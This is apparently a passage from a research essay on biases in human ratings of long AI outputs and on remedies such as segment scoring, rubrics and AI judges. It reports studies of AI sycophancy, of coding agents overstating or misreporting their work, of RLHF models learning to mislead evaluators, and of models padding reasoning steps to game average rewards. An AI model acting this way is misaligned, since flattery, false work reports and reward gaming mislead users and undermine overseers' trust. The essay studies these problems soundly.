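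If raters neglect length, extra text doesn't lower the rating and can even raise it slightly. Suppose segment quality varies at random, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten segments will be about 1.54 points above average, and the best of 20 about 1.87. Doubling the length would raise the expected peak-end score by about 0.16 without improving the typical segment.

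### The best order for an experience

Researchers who study services have solved a similar problem for experiences such as concerts and museum tours. Das Gupta, Karmarkar and Roels (2016), in *The Design of Experiential Services with Acclimation and Memory Decay*, worked out the best order of activities for customers who gradually forget them and who get used to whatever quality they have just experienced. Roels (2019), in *Optimal Structure of Experiential Services*, reviews and extends the model. In its simplest form, a customer's satisfaction is:

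S = δ^(T−1) × (x₁ − r₁) + … + δ × (x_(T−1) − r_(T−1)) + (x_T − r_T)

Here x₁ is the quality of the first of T activities, and r₁ is the level that the customer compares it with. The discount δ makes earlier activities count for less. After each activity, the comparison level moves towards the quality just experienced:

r_(t+1) = α × x_t + (1 − α) × r_t

Suppose four activities have qualities of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Customers start with a comparison level of 0 and adjust completely after each activity (α = 1), and each activity counts half as much as the next (δ = 0.5).

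| Order | Satisfaction |
|---|---|
| 8, 6, 4, 2 | −2.50 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 3.75 |
| 6, 4, 2, 8 | 5.25 |

All three orders have the same average quality. The last one works best because the steep climb from 2 to 8 comes at the end, when customers have partly forgotten the earlier disappointments. Das Gupta and colleagues found that if customers only forget or only adjust, quality should rise steadily. If they do both, short experiences should still rise, but long ones should follow a U shape and spend most of their time on the lowest-quality activities. The equivalent in a report would be a good opening, many mediocre pages and a strong conclusion.

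In this model, however, the provider arranges activities of fixed quality, whereas a language model can make any segment better or worse. Roels also considers a provider who can divide a limited amount of quality among the activities. If customers forget and adjust, and extra quality brings diminishing returns, the best plan can again be to raise quality steadily. Limited effort alone therefore doesn't explain a strong opening.

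First impressions or unread text could explain it, but the model includes neither. Roels assumes customers stay from beginning to end and notes that earlier formal models of the best sequence did not include primacy effects. In a later model, from *The Engineering of Consumer Experiences Under Affect Assimilation and Quality Contrast*, enjoyment of one activity can carry over to the next, so the best activity may belong at the beginning or in the middle.

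Li, Dai and Qi (2021), in *A Theory of Interior Peaks*, offer a closer parallel to the showpiece passage. They show that putting the best activity in the middle can be optimal if people remember it better than the others, but never if they forget all activities at the same rate. A low point should come immediately before or after the best activity, for contrast. All these models maximise customers' satisfaction, so they describe outputs that raters would like, which may not be accurate or complete.

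### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

A model can also please people through sycophancy, or telling them what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small trial with users went well, and the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

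This is good evidence that ratings can reward flattery, although OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It isn't evidence of an order effect, because the company did not compare flattery in the opening with flattery elsewhere. Paid raters can have a similar preference. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports Sharma and colleagues' finding that human evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. That finding also concerns whole responses, so it doesn't show an order effect either.

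Qi and colleagues found that direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, changed the model's choice of words most near the beginning of a response. The difference between the trained model and the original shrank as the response went on.

Preference training changed openings most, as it would if raters decided early. But the same pattern could appear even if raters read everything, because once the opening has set the answer and the tone, the original model may continue it much as the trained one would.

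### Final reports that overstate the work

Confident closing summaries are easiest to check in coding agents, which often work for a long time and then report what they did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, and compared each final response with a record of what the agent had read. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

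In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the final response either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap, although the researchers had asked agents to describe the scope of their work. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

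These results show weak work behind a strong ending, as the peak-end rule would predict. But the gaps were in the agents' reading, and the researchers didn't measure whether errors cluster in the middle of long texts.

Coding agents also often overstate their work in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues checked 435 reports from real conversations with developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them (*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, 2026). They separately studied 339 such claims that agents had admitted to after users challenged them, and 69% of these overstated the success of the work.

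In *AgentSWE* (2026), all nine unsupported final reports on building or improving agents claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. Random mistakes would probably have produced some reports that understated the work, so an incentive to claim success is a plausible cause.

None of these three studies shows that human ratings created the incentive. Yang and colleagues cite two cases more closely linked to scoring, but both involved automated scorers. In SALMON, an assistant learned to add statements that its answers were helpful or perfect, and the developers had to write a rule against it. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the results of an agent's actions learned to insert assurances of success, which raised the scores a judge gave it without making it more accurate.

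Some judges are harder to fool. Yang and colleagues also cite a test in which a fixed persuasive response that contained nothing about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4.

Developers may be able to reduce overstatement, but a model that improves on one test may still overstate its work on another. Digital Applied (2026), an outside review of the safety report for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, puts the model's rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. But in Smyth and colleagues' experiment, Fable 5 falsely claimed to have done a complete review in 39 of 100 runs.

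### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing. Evaluators judged the same model's outputs from before and after this training. On one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

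The researchers trained each question-answering model with one of two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbots and the other on people's judgments of arguments like those in the experiment. For programming, they replaced human ratings with a rule that rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests, after finding that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests themselves.

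| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, the question-answering models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators put in at least as much effort as before, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

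In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the training setup. The reward models were never given the passage the question was about. The model being trained was given such a short excerpt that about 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it. Neither could learn much about correctness, so persuasive arguments were the easiest way to earn a reward.

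Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model, full passages and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had fallen slightly in the original experiment. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three setups and did not rerun the human evaluations.

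The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about normal training, in which the reward model sees the relevant text. It better illustrates what can happen when whatever provides the reward can't check the answer. A rater who skips the page containing the evidence has a similar problem. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the order of material within an output, so their results don't show that models learned to exploit peaks, openings or endings.

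### Other explanations

Models may also write strong openings and confident conclusions because people do. OpenAI describes fine-tuning its models on ideal responses, written by people or other models, before applying reinforcement learning. If those responses open with a clear answer and close with a summary, a model can learn this structure by imitation. Human progress reports can also make work sound more complete than it is.

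Instructions are another possible cause. After an update made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) before it restored the old version. If an instruction can suppress flattery without retraining, another could encourage it. Many users also explicitly ask for an executive summary, so finding one in a report is weak evidence about how the model was trained.

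Ratings could reward longer outputs without any peak-end effect if raters simply prefer length, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* may have done. Wen and colleagues cite Singhal and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on a reward learned from Stack Exchange votes and got longer responses of lower quality. This links people's ratings to extra text fairly directly, but it suggests a bias other than duration neglect.

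Comparing the same model before and after training on ratings, with the same instructions, helps to rule out imitation and prompting as causes of a behaviour. Wen and colleagues did this for persuasive arguments, and Qi and colleagues did it for openings. The studies of overstated reports tested finished products that had already had several kinds of training. Smyth and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what graders appear to reward, though those graders need not be people.

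### A better output or a better-remembered one

A strong opening or a clear summary can make an output better. Yang and colleagues note that developers use agents' summaries to decide which work to review, accept or investigate. If two reports contain the same analysis, a rater is right to prefer the one whose main result is easier to find. Rewarding a summary becomes harmful when the summary misdescribes the analysis or took effort that should have gone into the analysis.

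Medicine has a similar dilemma. Armitage asks whether doctors should add mild discomfort to the end of procedures such as colonoscopies so that patients remember them as less unpleasant. If more patients return for screening as a result, doctors can catch disease earlier, which also saves money.

Patients who don't know why the procedure is longer can't give informed consent, and telling them might weaken its effect on their memory. Armitage also rejects the defence that the extra discomfort is only a side effect, because the doctor uses it to produce the better memory. He concludes that prolonging the procedure without fully informing patients fails to respect their autonomy.

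The case for improving ratings in this way is weaker. A better memory can benefit a patient's health, but a rater's good memory of a bad report doesn't help someone who needs a correct one. Armitage's concern about consent also suggests asking whether users would still approve if they knew how the model had divided its effort. Most would be glad that it had put the main finding first, but few would accept that it had skipped a third of the files to polish the conclusion.

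Armitage mentions pain relief at the worst moment as another way to improve patients' memories of a procedure, and this would improve the procedure itself as well. Similarly, correcting the worst error in a report improves both the report and the rater's memory of it. Ending with an honest note that three files went unread makes a report more useful, but it may leave the rater with a worse final impression.

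## Rating a long output in parts

Peak, ending and order effects arise when a rater turns many impressions into one judgment. A project can avoid this by doing the combining itself. It divides the output into segments, asks raters to score each one, chooses the weights in advance, and calculates the overall score:

overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is the first segment's score, w₁ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1.

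If all ten segments have equal weight, response A from the peak-end section scores 6.0 and response B scores 5.6, so A wins no matter which passages the raters remember best. But the result depends on the weights, which someone still has to choose. B's first and last segments score 8 and the other eight average 5, so B's overall score is 5 + 3v, where v is the combined weight of the first and last segments (0.2 when all weights are equal). If the task's owner decides openings and endings matter most and sets v above one third, B wins again.

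Other rules for combining the scores also disagree about the winner.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.0 | 5.6 | A |
| 40% of the weight on the first and last segments | 6.0 | 6.2 | B |
| Worst segment only | 6 | 4 | A |
| Best segment only | 6 | 9 | B |
| Last segment only | 6 | 8 | B |

An owner who counted only the last segment would build an extreme recency effect into the formula, but other people could see that rule and object to it, which they can't do when the weights are in a rater's head. Equal weights can also be a poor choice. If nine segments of a legal memo score 7 and a tenth scores 0 because it cites an invented court case, the memo averages 6.3, which is higher than A's score.

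### Checking summaries clause by clause

Much of the current work on segment ratings builds on projects from 2023, including *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), which studied how people judge whether a source document supports a long summary. Its survey of 162 papers on summaries of at least 150 words found that 73% included no human evaluation. Of the 44 papers that did include one, 37 had raters judge the whole summary at once.

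The researchers compared single overall scores with clause-by-clause ratings on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Three raters gave each summary a single score. Three others marked whether the source supported each clause, and the share of supported clauses became the score. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories. For the articles it fell from 11.8 to 7.3, or from 11.7 to 9.3 when the summarising models couldn't copy long phrases.

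Part of this improvement comes from averaging, which tends to cancel out a rater's random errors on individual clauses. Different people also did the two tasks. Clause ratings made the results more precise but didn't change the ranking of the summarising systems.

Rating a long output clause by clause takes time. In a related experiment, the median judgment took 41 seconds, and at that rate a report with 100 clauses would take more than an hour to rate. Krishna and colleagues found that rating a random half of the clauses produced a similar ranking of summaries to rating all of them (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), although the spread between raters rose by 30–40%.

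Sampling works for estimating an average, but it can miss a single serious error. A rater who checks a random half of the clauses has a 50% chance of missing one dangerous claim. If three raters each check an independently chosen half, all three will miss it one time in eight. The researchers acknowledge that sampling may fail when a summary has very few errors, but the systems they tested made many. The risk is greater for a polished report with one wrong figure.

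### Qualities that divide well and badly

Krishna and colleagues tested only whether the source supported the text. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried the method on other qualities. Six physicians judged 300 answers that doctors, GPT-4 and a Llama model had written to patients' questions. They rated some answers as a whole and others by scoring up to six randomly chosen sentences, each highlighted within the full answer. The table shows agreement between physicians, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover two ways of coding the sentence ratings.

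| Quality | Whole answer | By sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

Rating by sentence improved agreement on correctness but made agreement on relevance much worse. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can check a single sentence against medical knowledge, whereas relevance depends on several sentences together. The physicians also judged nearly every sentence correct, which makes their high agreement on correctness less impressive.

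The method also changed how the doctors' answers compared with the models'. Rated as a whole, the doctors' answers scored 0.78 for correctness and the models' scored 0.92 and 0.93. Rated by sentence, the doctors' answers scored 0.99, GPT-4's 0.98 and Llama's 0.93. The researchers suspect that a halo effect or length bias made the models' longer, more elaborate answers seem more correct. But physicians rating whole answers may also have noticed important omissions in the doctors' shorter ones, which sentence ratings can miss because every sentence in an incomplete answer can be true.

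Rating six sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for rating the whole answer. Rating three sentences took about as long as rating the whole answer, and the results correlated above 0.8 with those from rating six.

### Training on marked passages

Segment ratings can also train models. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had raters mark irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text within sentences, factual errors by sentence, and missing information for the whole answer. They trained a separate reward model for each type of error and used a weighted sum of their scores to train a language model.

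According to the researchers, marking errors cost no more than collecting preferences, since both tasks took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question. But raters marked errors in only one answer per question, while they compared four when giving preferences, so marking took longer per answer.

The resulting model made fewer errors of every type than one trained on preferences. Raters preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of 200 comparisons and the other model's in 24.5%, a gap that could be due to chance. The tasks were also short, with reference answers averaging about 65 words.

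When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, the model's answers became 46% longer. The reward models scored them as more factual and complete, but less relevant. Developers who train on segment ratings therefore still have to decide how much each quality should count.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) let raters mark any passage they liked or disliked in two long responses before choosing the better one. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than choosing without marking passages. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained a model on comparisons between each version and the next.

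Each comparison is mostly about one passage, so a strong ending elsewhere in the response can't determine the result. Based on human judges' choices, a model trained on these comparisons would beat one trained on ordinary preferences an estimated 73% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 51% to 81%. The researchers used a small model and don't know whether the method would improve the best current ones.

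Raters of these responses could choose which passages to mark, and they almost never marked exactly the same ones. They may have noticed different faults or skipped different parts. Clause-by-clause rating is slower, but raters must judge every selected clause, including those near the end.

### Steps in a mathematical solution

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 labels on individual steps in 75,000 AI-written solutions to mathematics problems. Raters had to pass a 30-question screening test, and the researchers later removed those whose work got worse. They trained one reward model on the step labels and another on whether each final answer was correct. Each model then chose among 100 attempts at each question from recent science and mathematics exams. The step-trained model chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, and the other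 model 63.8%.

The two models had different training data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller comparison that used the same solutions for both. Earlier work by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues think step labels help more when there are many of them.

Some researchers have scored a solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is correct. If every step has a 95% chance of being right, a 10-step solution scores 0.60 and a 20-step one scores 0.36. This is reasonable for a proof, which is invalid if any step is wrong, but a long report can still be useful with one minor mistake.

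Raters also stopped labelling at the first wrong step. If they rated a report this way, the score would depend on the earliest error and they would leave the remaining pages unread. The opening would then influence the score even more than it does when raters skim.

### When models exploit the combining rule

The rule for combining part scores matters more once a model is trained on the combined score. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, trained a model on medical questions with an automatic scorer that rated each reasoning step. When the reward was the average step score, it rose almost to its maximum, but accuracy ended 0.9 percentage points below the untrained model's. Using the lowest step score as the reward instead raised accuracy by 8.5 points.

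An average score is easy to inflate with extra steps. Three steps scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.7. Adding three trivial steps that score 1.0 raises the average to 0.85, but the lowest score stays at 0.3. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model trained partly on average step correctness learned to split simple operations into needless sub-steps. A model rewarded for the average score of its paragraphs could similarly pad a report with safe, obvious paragraphs.

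*SCOPE-RL* (2026) warns that adding rewards can let length offset poor quality, while multiplying them can let one type of fault cancel the whole reward. It caps each penalty so that no type of fault can reduce the reward to zero.

The best rule also varies between projects. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) used step scores to choose between mathematical solutions, and the average did slightly better than the minimum, while the maximum did poorly. *SPARE* (2025) got its best results from the last step's score alone. A scorer that has read all the earlier steps may take them into account when it scores the last one, so this result may not be the strong recency effect it resembles.

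Most of these scores came from models, because labelling every step by hand is expensive. However, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that one automatic method, which estimates a step's quality from how often solutions continuing from it reach the correct answer, worked less well than human labels or an AI judge.

### Steps in an agent's work

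An agent's work is harder to divide. A single step could be a command, a message to another agent or a whole subtask. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for labelling agent records, built partly because ordinary text-labelling tools don't recognise such units. It is also often harder to tell whether one action was correct than whether a step in mathematics was, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes.

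People often disagree about where a long run went wrong. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students looked for the step that caused each failure. Two students examining the same run picked the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), raters agreed 88.4% of the time on whether a run had succeeded. The two agreement rates aren't directly comparable, because chance agreement is about 50% for success or failure and much lower for one step among many.

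Raters do better when they don't have to find the step themselves. The raters in *AURA-Eval* (2026) labelled one highlighted thought or action at a time, and their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance. Agreement also varies with the type of step. In an audit of AI-generated labels for *PRO-Step* (2026), it was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, which was judged on whether it added anything new and useful.

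The number of steps to label is another obstacle. The 1,794 coding-agent runs in *Failure as a Process* (2026) contain more than 63,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people independently reviewed every failed run and settled the final labels. Their agreement was high (0.78 to 0.94), but both reviewers started from the same draft, so anchoring could explain some of it. Judging whole runs also takes a lot of time. *OSReward* (2026) used three raters per run, plus further checks, which took roughly 800 hours.

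### Rating during an experience

Participants in some peak-end experiments rated their feelings continuously, for example by moving a slider during a film clip. Researchers who study audio and video quality similarly have people adjust a slider as a recording plays. The ratings show how quality changed during the recording, and researchers can average them without relying on anyone's memory.

This method is hard to apply to text because readers set their own pace. Someone who rereads a confusing paragraph for two minutes would give it far more weight in an average over time. Asking for a score at the end of each page would avoid this problem but interrupt the reading.

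Rating along the way may also change the final judgment. *Combining Experiences Over Time* (Ariely, 1998) tested this with painful pressure. Without continuous ratings, people's overall judgments mainly followed the final intensity and the trend during the second half. Reporting the intensity continuously moderated these judgments. *On the making of an experience* describes two other experiments, in which the effect of changing intensity on the overall rating depended on whether the experience seemed like one piece or several parts.

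In Fredrickson and Kahneman's second film experiment, a clip's length mattered slightly more for people the researchers had encouraged to judge the clips while watching. But the cold-water result held whether or not people gave continuous reports.

The closest evidence on reading suggests the opposite of what Ariely found. In Qiao and Lagnado's criminal-case experiments, people gave extra weight to the last evidence only when they judged the evidence piece by piece. A project that asks raters for page scores and then an overall score could therefore strengthen a recency effect. Calculating the overall score from the page scores avoids a separate final judgment, although a strong first page could still influence the scores for later pages.

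### Qualities that belong to the whole

The main objection to rating in parts is that some qualities, such as consistency, can only be judged across the whole output. Suppose page three of an investment report makes a good case for buying a company and page nine makes an equally good case for selling it. Each page deserves an 8 on its own, but together they don't tell the reader whether to buy or sell. Similarly, ten copies of the same excellent page would average 8, even though nine of them add nothing.

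Jahan and colleagues scored pairs of long answers on several qualities with automatic tools, then tested which scores predicted the human preference. Coherence and completeness were the strongest predictors, ahead of factuality and fluency. An average of segment ratings that ignores coherence and completeness would therefore miss much of what raters respond to.

Raters can assign some of these faults to a segment if they know what came before it. Wu and colleagues' raters marked repetition and incoherence where they occurred, and *VersaPRM* (2025) gives a lower label to a step that only restates earlier information. But this means reading the segments in order, so early impressions can still affect later scores. If raters see the segments shuffled or in isolation, they can't recognise repetition.

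A contradiction involves at least two segments, and it may not be clear which one is wrong. Bologna and colleagues warn that sentence ratings can miss errors that arise between sentences, such as dosage errors. Missing information doesn't belong to any segment, and raters need expertise to notice it. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), raters who knew more about a topic had more specific expectations about how much support each claim needed.

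Adding a holistic score to the segment average can bring back the original bias. If raters judge wholes by the peak-end rule, B wins again once the holistic score makes up more than about 14% of the total. It is safer to ask narrower questions about the whole, such as whether any two pages contradict each other or whether the report omits something the user asked for. Raters can answer these without deciding how good the report felt, and the answers can go into a rubric.

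### Collecting both kinds of rating

Holistic scores are still useful for measuring bias when a project collects them alongside segment scores. The difference between a rater's holistic score and the planned weighted average measures how far the rater's judgment departs from the owner's weights. For a peak-end rater, this difference is 0 for A and 2.9 for B. Researchers could test what predicts the difference across many reports. If it grows when the best segment comes last, raters are probably overweighting endings. If it depends on contradictions and omissions that other raters found, the holistic scores reflect real problems that the segment scores don't capture.

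In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), three annotators marked specific problems in texts and also judged whether each text was "slop" overall. Verbosity was a core sign of slop for all three, but they gave different weight to factuality, bias and coherence. A similar analysis could compare problems in the opening, middle and ending.

Some projects collect both kinds of label in ways that can't show this gap. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks written laboratory procedures, counts a procedure as correct in its main experiments exactly when all its steps are correct. The model makes a separate prediction for the whole procedure, but its training labels include no incorrect procedure whose steps are all correct.

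In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), raters mark each requirement of an agent's task as passed or failed. If the run failed, they also mark the step that caused the failure and the step where the agent first recognised it. Unlike a single score for the whole run, these labels can distinguish an early mistake that the agent noticed quickly from one that went unnoticed for 50 steps. In 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent, two raters agreed on whether the agent had completed the whole task.

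*Beyond Correctness* (2025) filters solutions for training by how well their step scores match the final result. The same filter would be risky for human ratings of long reports, because it would remove responses like B, whose part ratings don't match the overall rating and which most need rechecking.

When the same person rates both the segments and the whole, one rating can influence the other, as may have happened in Smith and colleagues' experiment. To test for this, a project could randomly assign half its raters to give the holistic score first and half to rate the segments first. If the two groups' holistic scores differed, rating the segments first would have changed the judgment of the whole.

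## Changing the rating task, and using AI judges

A project can keep holistic ratings but change how people give them, or it can use an AI judge instead. Most changes to the task address one bias and leave others in place.

| Change | Bias it could reduce | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Show each pair in both orders | Position bias | Extra weight on an output's opening, peak or ending |
| Let raters reread without a time limit | Recency and peak effects that come from memory | First impressions |
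| Ask questions about the middle | Extra weight on the opening because of unread text | The halo effect |
| Shorten sessions and add breaks | Fatigue | Carry-over from the previous item |
| Score separate criteria | The halo effect and hidden weights | One impression behind all the scores |
| Have an AI system point out errors | Missed errors | Anchoring on the AI system's opinion |

### Swapping two outputs

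Randomising which output appears first balances out position bias over many comparisons, and showing each pair in both orders balances it out within the pair. Neither method changes the order of the content within an output, so neither removes the extra preference raters may have for strong endings.

Swapping the order of responses A and B from the peak-end section doesn't correct the peak-end bias. B's average quality is 0.4 below A's, but raters who follow the peak-end rule score B 2.5 higher, a bias of 2.9. If they also favour whichever response comes second by 0.13, B leads by 2.37 and wins about 91% of the time when it appears first, and leads by 2.63 and wins about 93% of the time when it appears second. Averaging the two leads gives 2.5, which removes the 0.13 order effect but leaves the full peak-end bias of 2.9.

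Unlike randomising, showing both orders also reveals which individual choices depend on position. If a rater picks the left-hand report both times, the project can record a tie or ask someone else. But it doubles the reading, and a rater who remembers the first comparison may just repeat their first answer.

### Looping clips and rereading

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) asked people to compare short videos of agents' behaviour. The researchers thought that viewers might give extra weight to the later and more intense parts of a video (the peak-end effect), so they placed the two clips side by side, looped them endlessly and set no time limit. They hoped this would partly reduce the effect, but did not measure whether it did.

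Looping a clip may reduce ending effects, because viewers can decide at any point and the last thing they saw need not be the clip's ending. It probably does less to reduce peak effects, because a robot's spectacular fall repeats on every loop.

Text doesn't replay on its own, so raters reread only if they choose to. The raters in PreferRead who reread anything mostly finished on the response they preferred, which suggests that a project should specify what to reread, such as the middle pages of both reports. A second reading should reduce a recency effect that comes from memory, but it would have little effect on raters who believe that endings matter more.

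Page layout can make rereading easier. *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, a preregistered study by Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues, found that all five people who rated texts one at a time disliked scrolling between the text and the questions. A new layout kept the text in view and halved the page length. Raters' consistency was almost the same (0.975 against 0.965, where 1 is perfect), though they chose the middle rating less often. With only five raters per layout and short texts, these results are weak evidence about long reports, where scrolling is presumably a bigger nuisance.

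### Questions about the middle, and shorter sessions

Rereading can't help with pages that a rater never reached. Comprehension questions can detect skipped pages, provided that raters can't answer them from the summary or the headings. If a rater skips 40% of a report's pages and each question concerns a page chosen at random, one question would expose the skipping about 40% of the time, and three would do so about 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). Raters who expect such questions also have a reason to read everything.

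The questions could introduce their own bias, since people may remember a passage better after answering a question about it. Choosing the pages at random spreads this effect over the whole report.

Shorter sessions and breaks are meant to reduce fatigue. Canvas graders gave lower scores later in the queue, so limiting sessions to about 20 items might prevent some of this drift. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had each participant check 42 sentences but analysed only the first 28, because people worked at different speeds. The same cutoff would also exclude the ratings people made when they were most tired.

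Shorter sessions would be a mistake if scores fall because raters are learning to spot common faults, since raters would stop before they had learned much. A project could test this by giving half its raters a long break midway. If fatigue is the cause, their scores should recover after the break.

### What a rubric separates

A rubric is a list of separate criteria, such as factuality and coherence, each judged on its own. It makes raters consider the same questions for every output and lets the task's owner choose how much each criterion counts, but it does not make raters agree. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) assembled nine sets of rubric ratings from seven public benchmarks. In the six sets where several people rated the same items on graded scales, agreement between one rater and the average of the others ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, where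 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The lowest figure, 0.29, was for whole dialogues, compared with 0.36 for single turns from the same benchmark.

Criteria can also change during a session. According to *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) found that people refine their criteria as they grade, partly in response to the outputs they happen to see. A rater may therefore apply a stricter idea of "complete" to the ninth report than to the first, and the written rubric doesn't show this carry-over effect.

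A valid rubric should also cover what makes one output better than another. Jahan and colleagues tested nine criteria on pairs of long answers: specificity, grammar, fluency, completeness, coherence, relevance, conciseness, use of examples and factuality. They scored the answers automatically, so the results don't show how well human raters apply the criteria. A formula based on the nine scores correctly predicted people's preferred answer in 68% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o did about as well without the criteria (69.4%) as with them (69.8%).

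The nine criteria miss something, but the 32% of choices they fail to predict aren't all evidence against them. People contradict themselves too often for any formula to predict every choice. They can also prefer the worse answer, so a rubric that predicted their choices perfectly would reproduce their biases.

Relevance had a weight of −0.31 in the formula, as if people preferred less relevant answers when everything else was equal. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers may score well on relevance without pleasing readers. The negative weight could also come from overlap between the criteria. If relevance and coherence scores mostly rise and fall together, a regression can give one a large positive weight and the other a negative one, in which case neither weight shows what people value.

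### Whether separate criteria are independent

Ratings of separate criteria generally aren't independent when one rater gives them all. The 0.94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness in *HelpSteer2* could reflect a halo effect or real overlap, and human ratings alone can't show which. AI judges are easier to test, because a researcher can have the same judge rate one criterion with or without the others.

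In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey of the Collective Intelligence Project reports that one model gave an argument 5.0 out of 5 for clarity when that was the only criterion, and 4.0 when it scored several criteria together. Across the tests, average clarity scores were about 3.5% lower when clarity came last in the list of criteria. The order of criteria in a rubric can therefore also affect scores, and projects can balance this effect by shuffling the criteria.

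The full-point drop is one example, and the effect isn't always so important. Rao and Callison-Burch had language models judge each criterion separately and then judge whole rubrics at once. The change altered some of their figures but not their main conclusions.

On a set of long answers to Reddit questions, the AI judges matched the human score 65% to 72% of the time. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched it 68% of the time, and no judge's rate differed significantly from that. This could mean that one author really was better on most criteria, or that a general impression of each author's style influenced all the human scores.

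Listing criteria also doesn't ensure that a judge will weigh them as intended. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), adding a six-criterion rubric to the instructions raised a small model's accuracy from 63.8% to 66.8%. Reweighting the same six qualities to fit the reference preferences raised it to 68.6%. The rubric left the weights the model gave these qualities slightly further from the target weights than before. As with segment ratings, it is safer to collect a score for each criterion and combine the scores with a formula.

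The choice of judge still matters when the rubric is fixed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained a model on rubric scores from five AI judges in turn. The model's accuracy on a science test ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%, depending on the judge. With several of the judges, training also made the model's responses much longer, so a rubric doesn't necessarily prevent a model from learning to pad its answers.

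### AI help for human raters

An AI system can read a long output and point out possible errors, while a person still makes the judgment. This could help most with the middle of a report, where a rater who skims is likely to miss errors.

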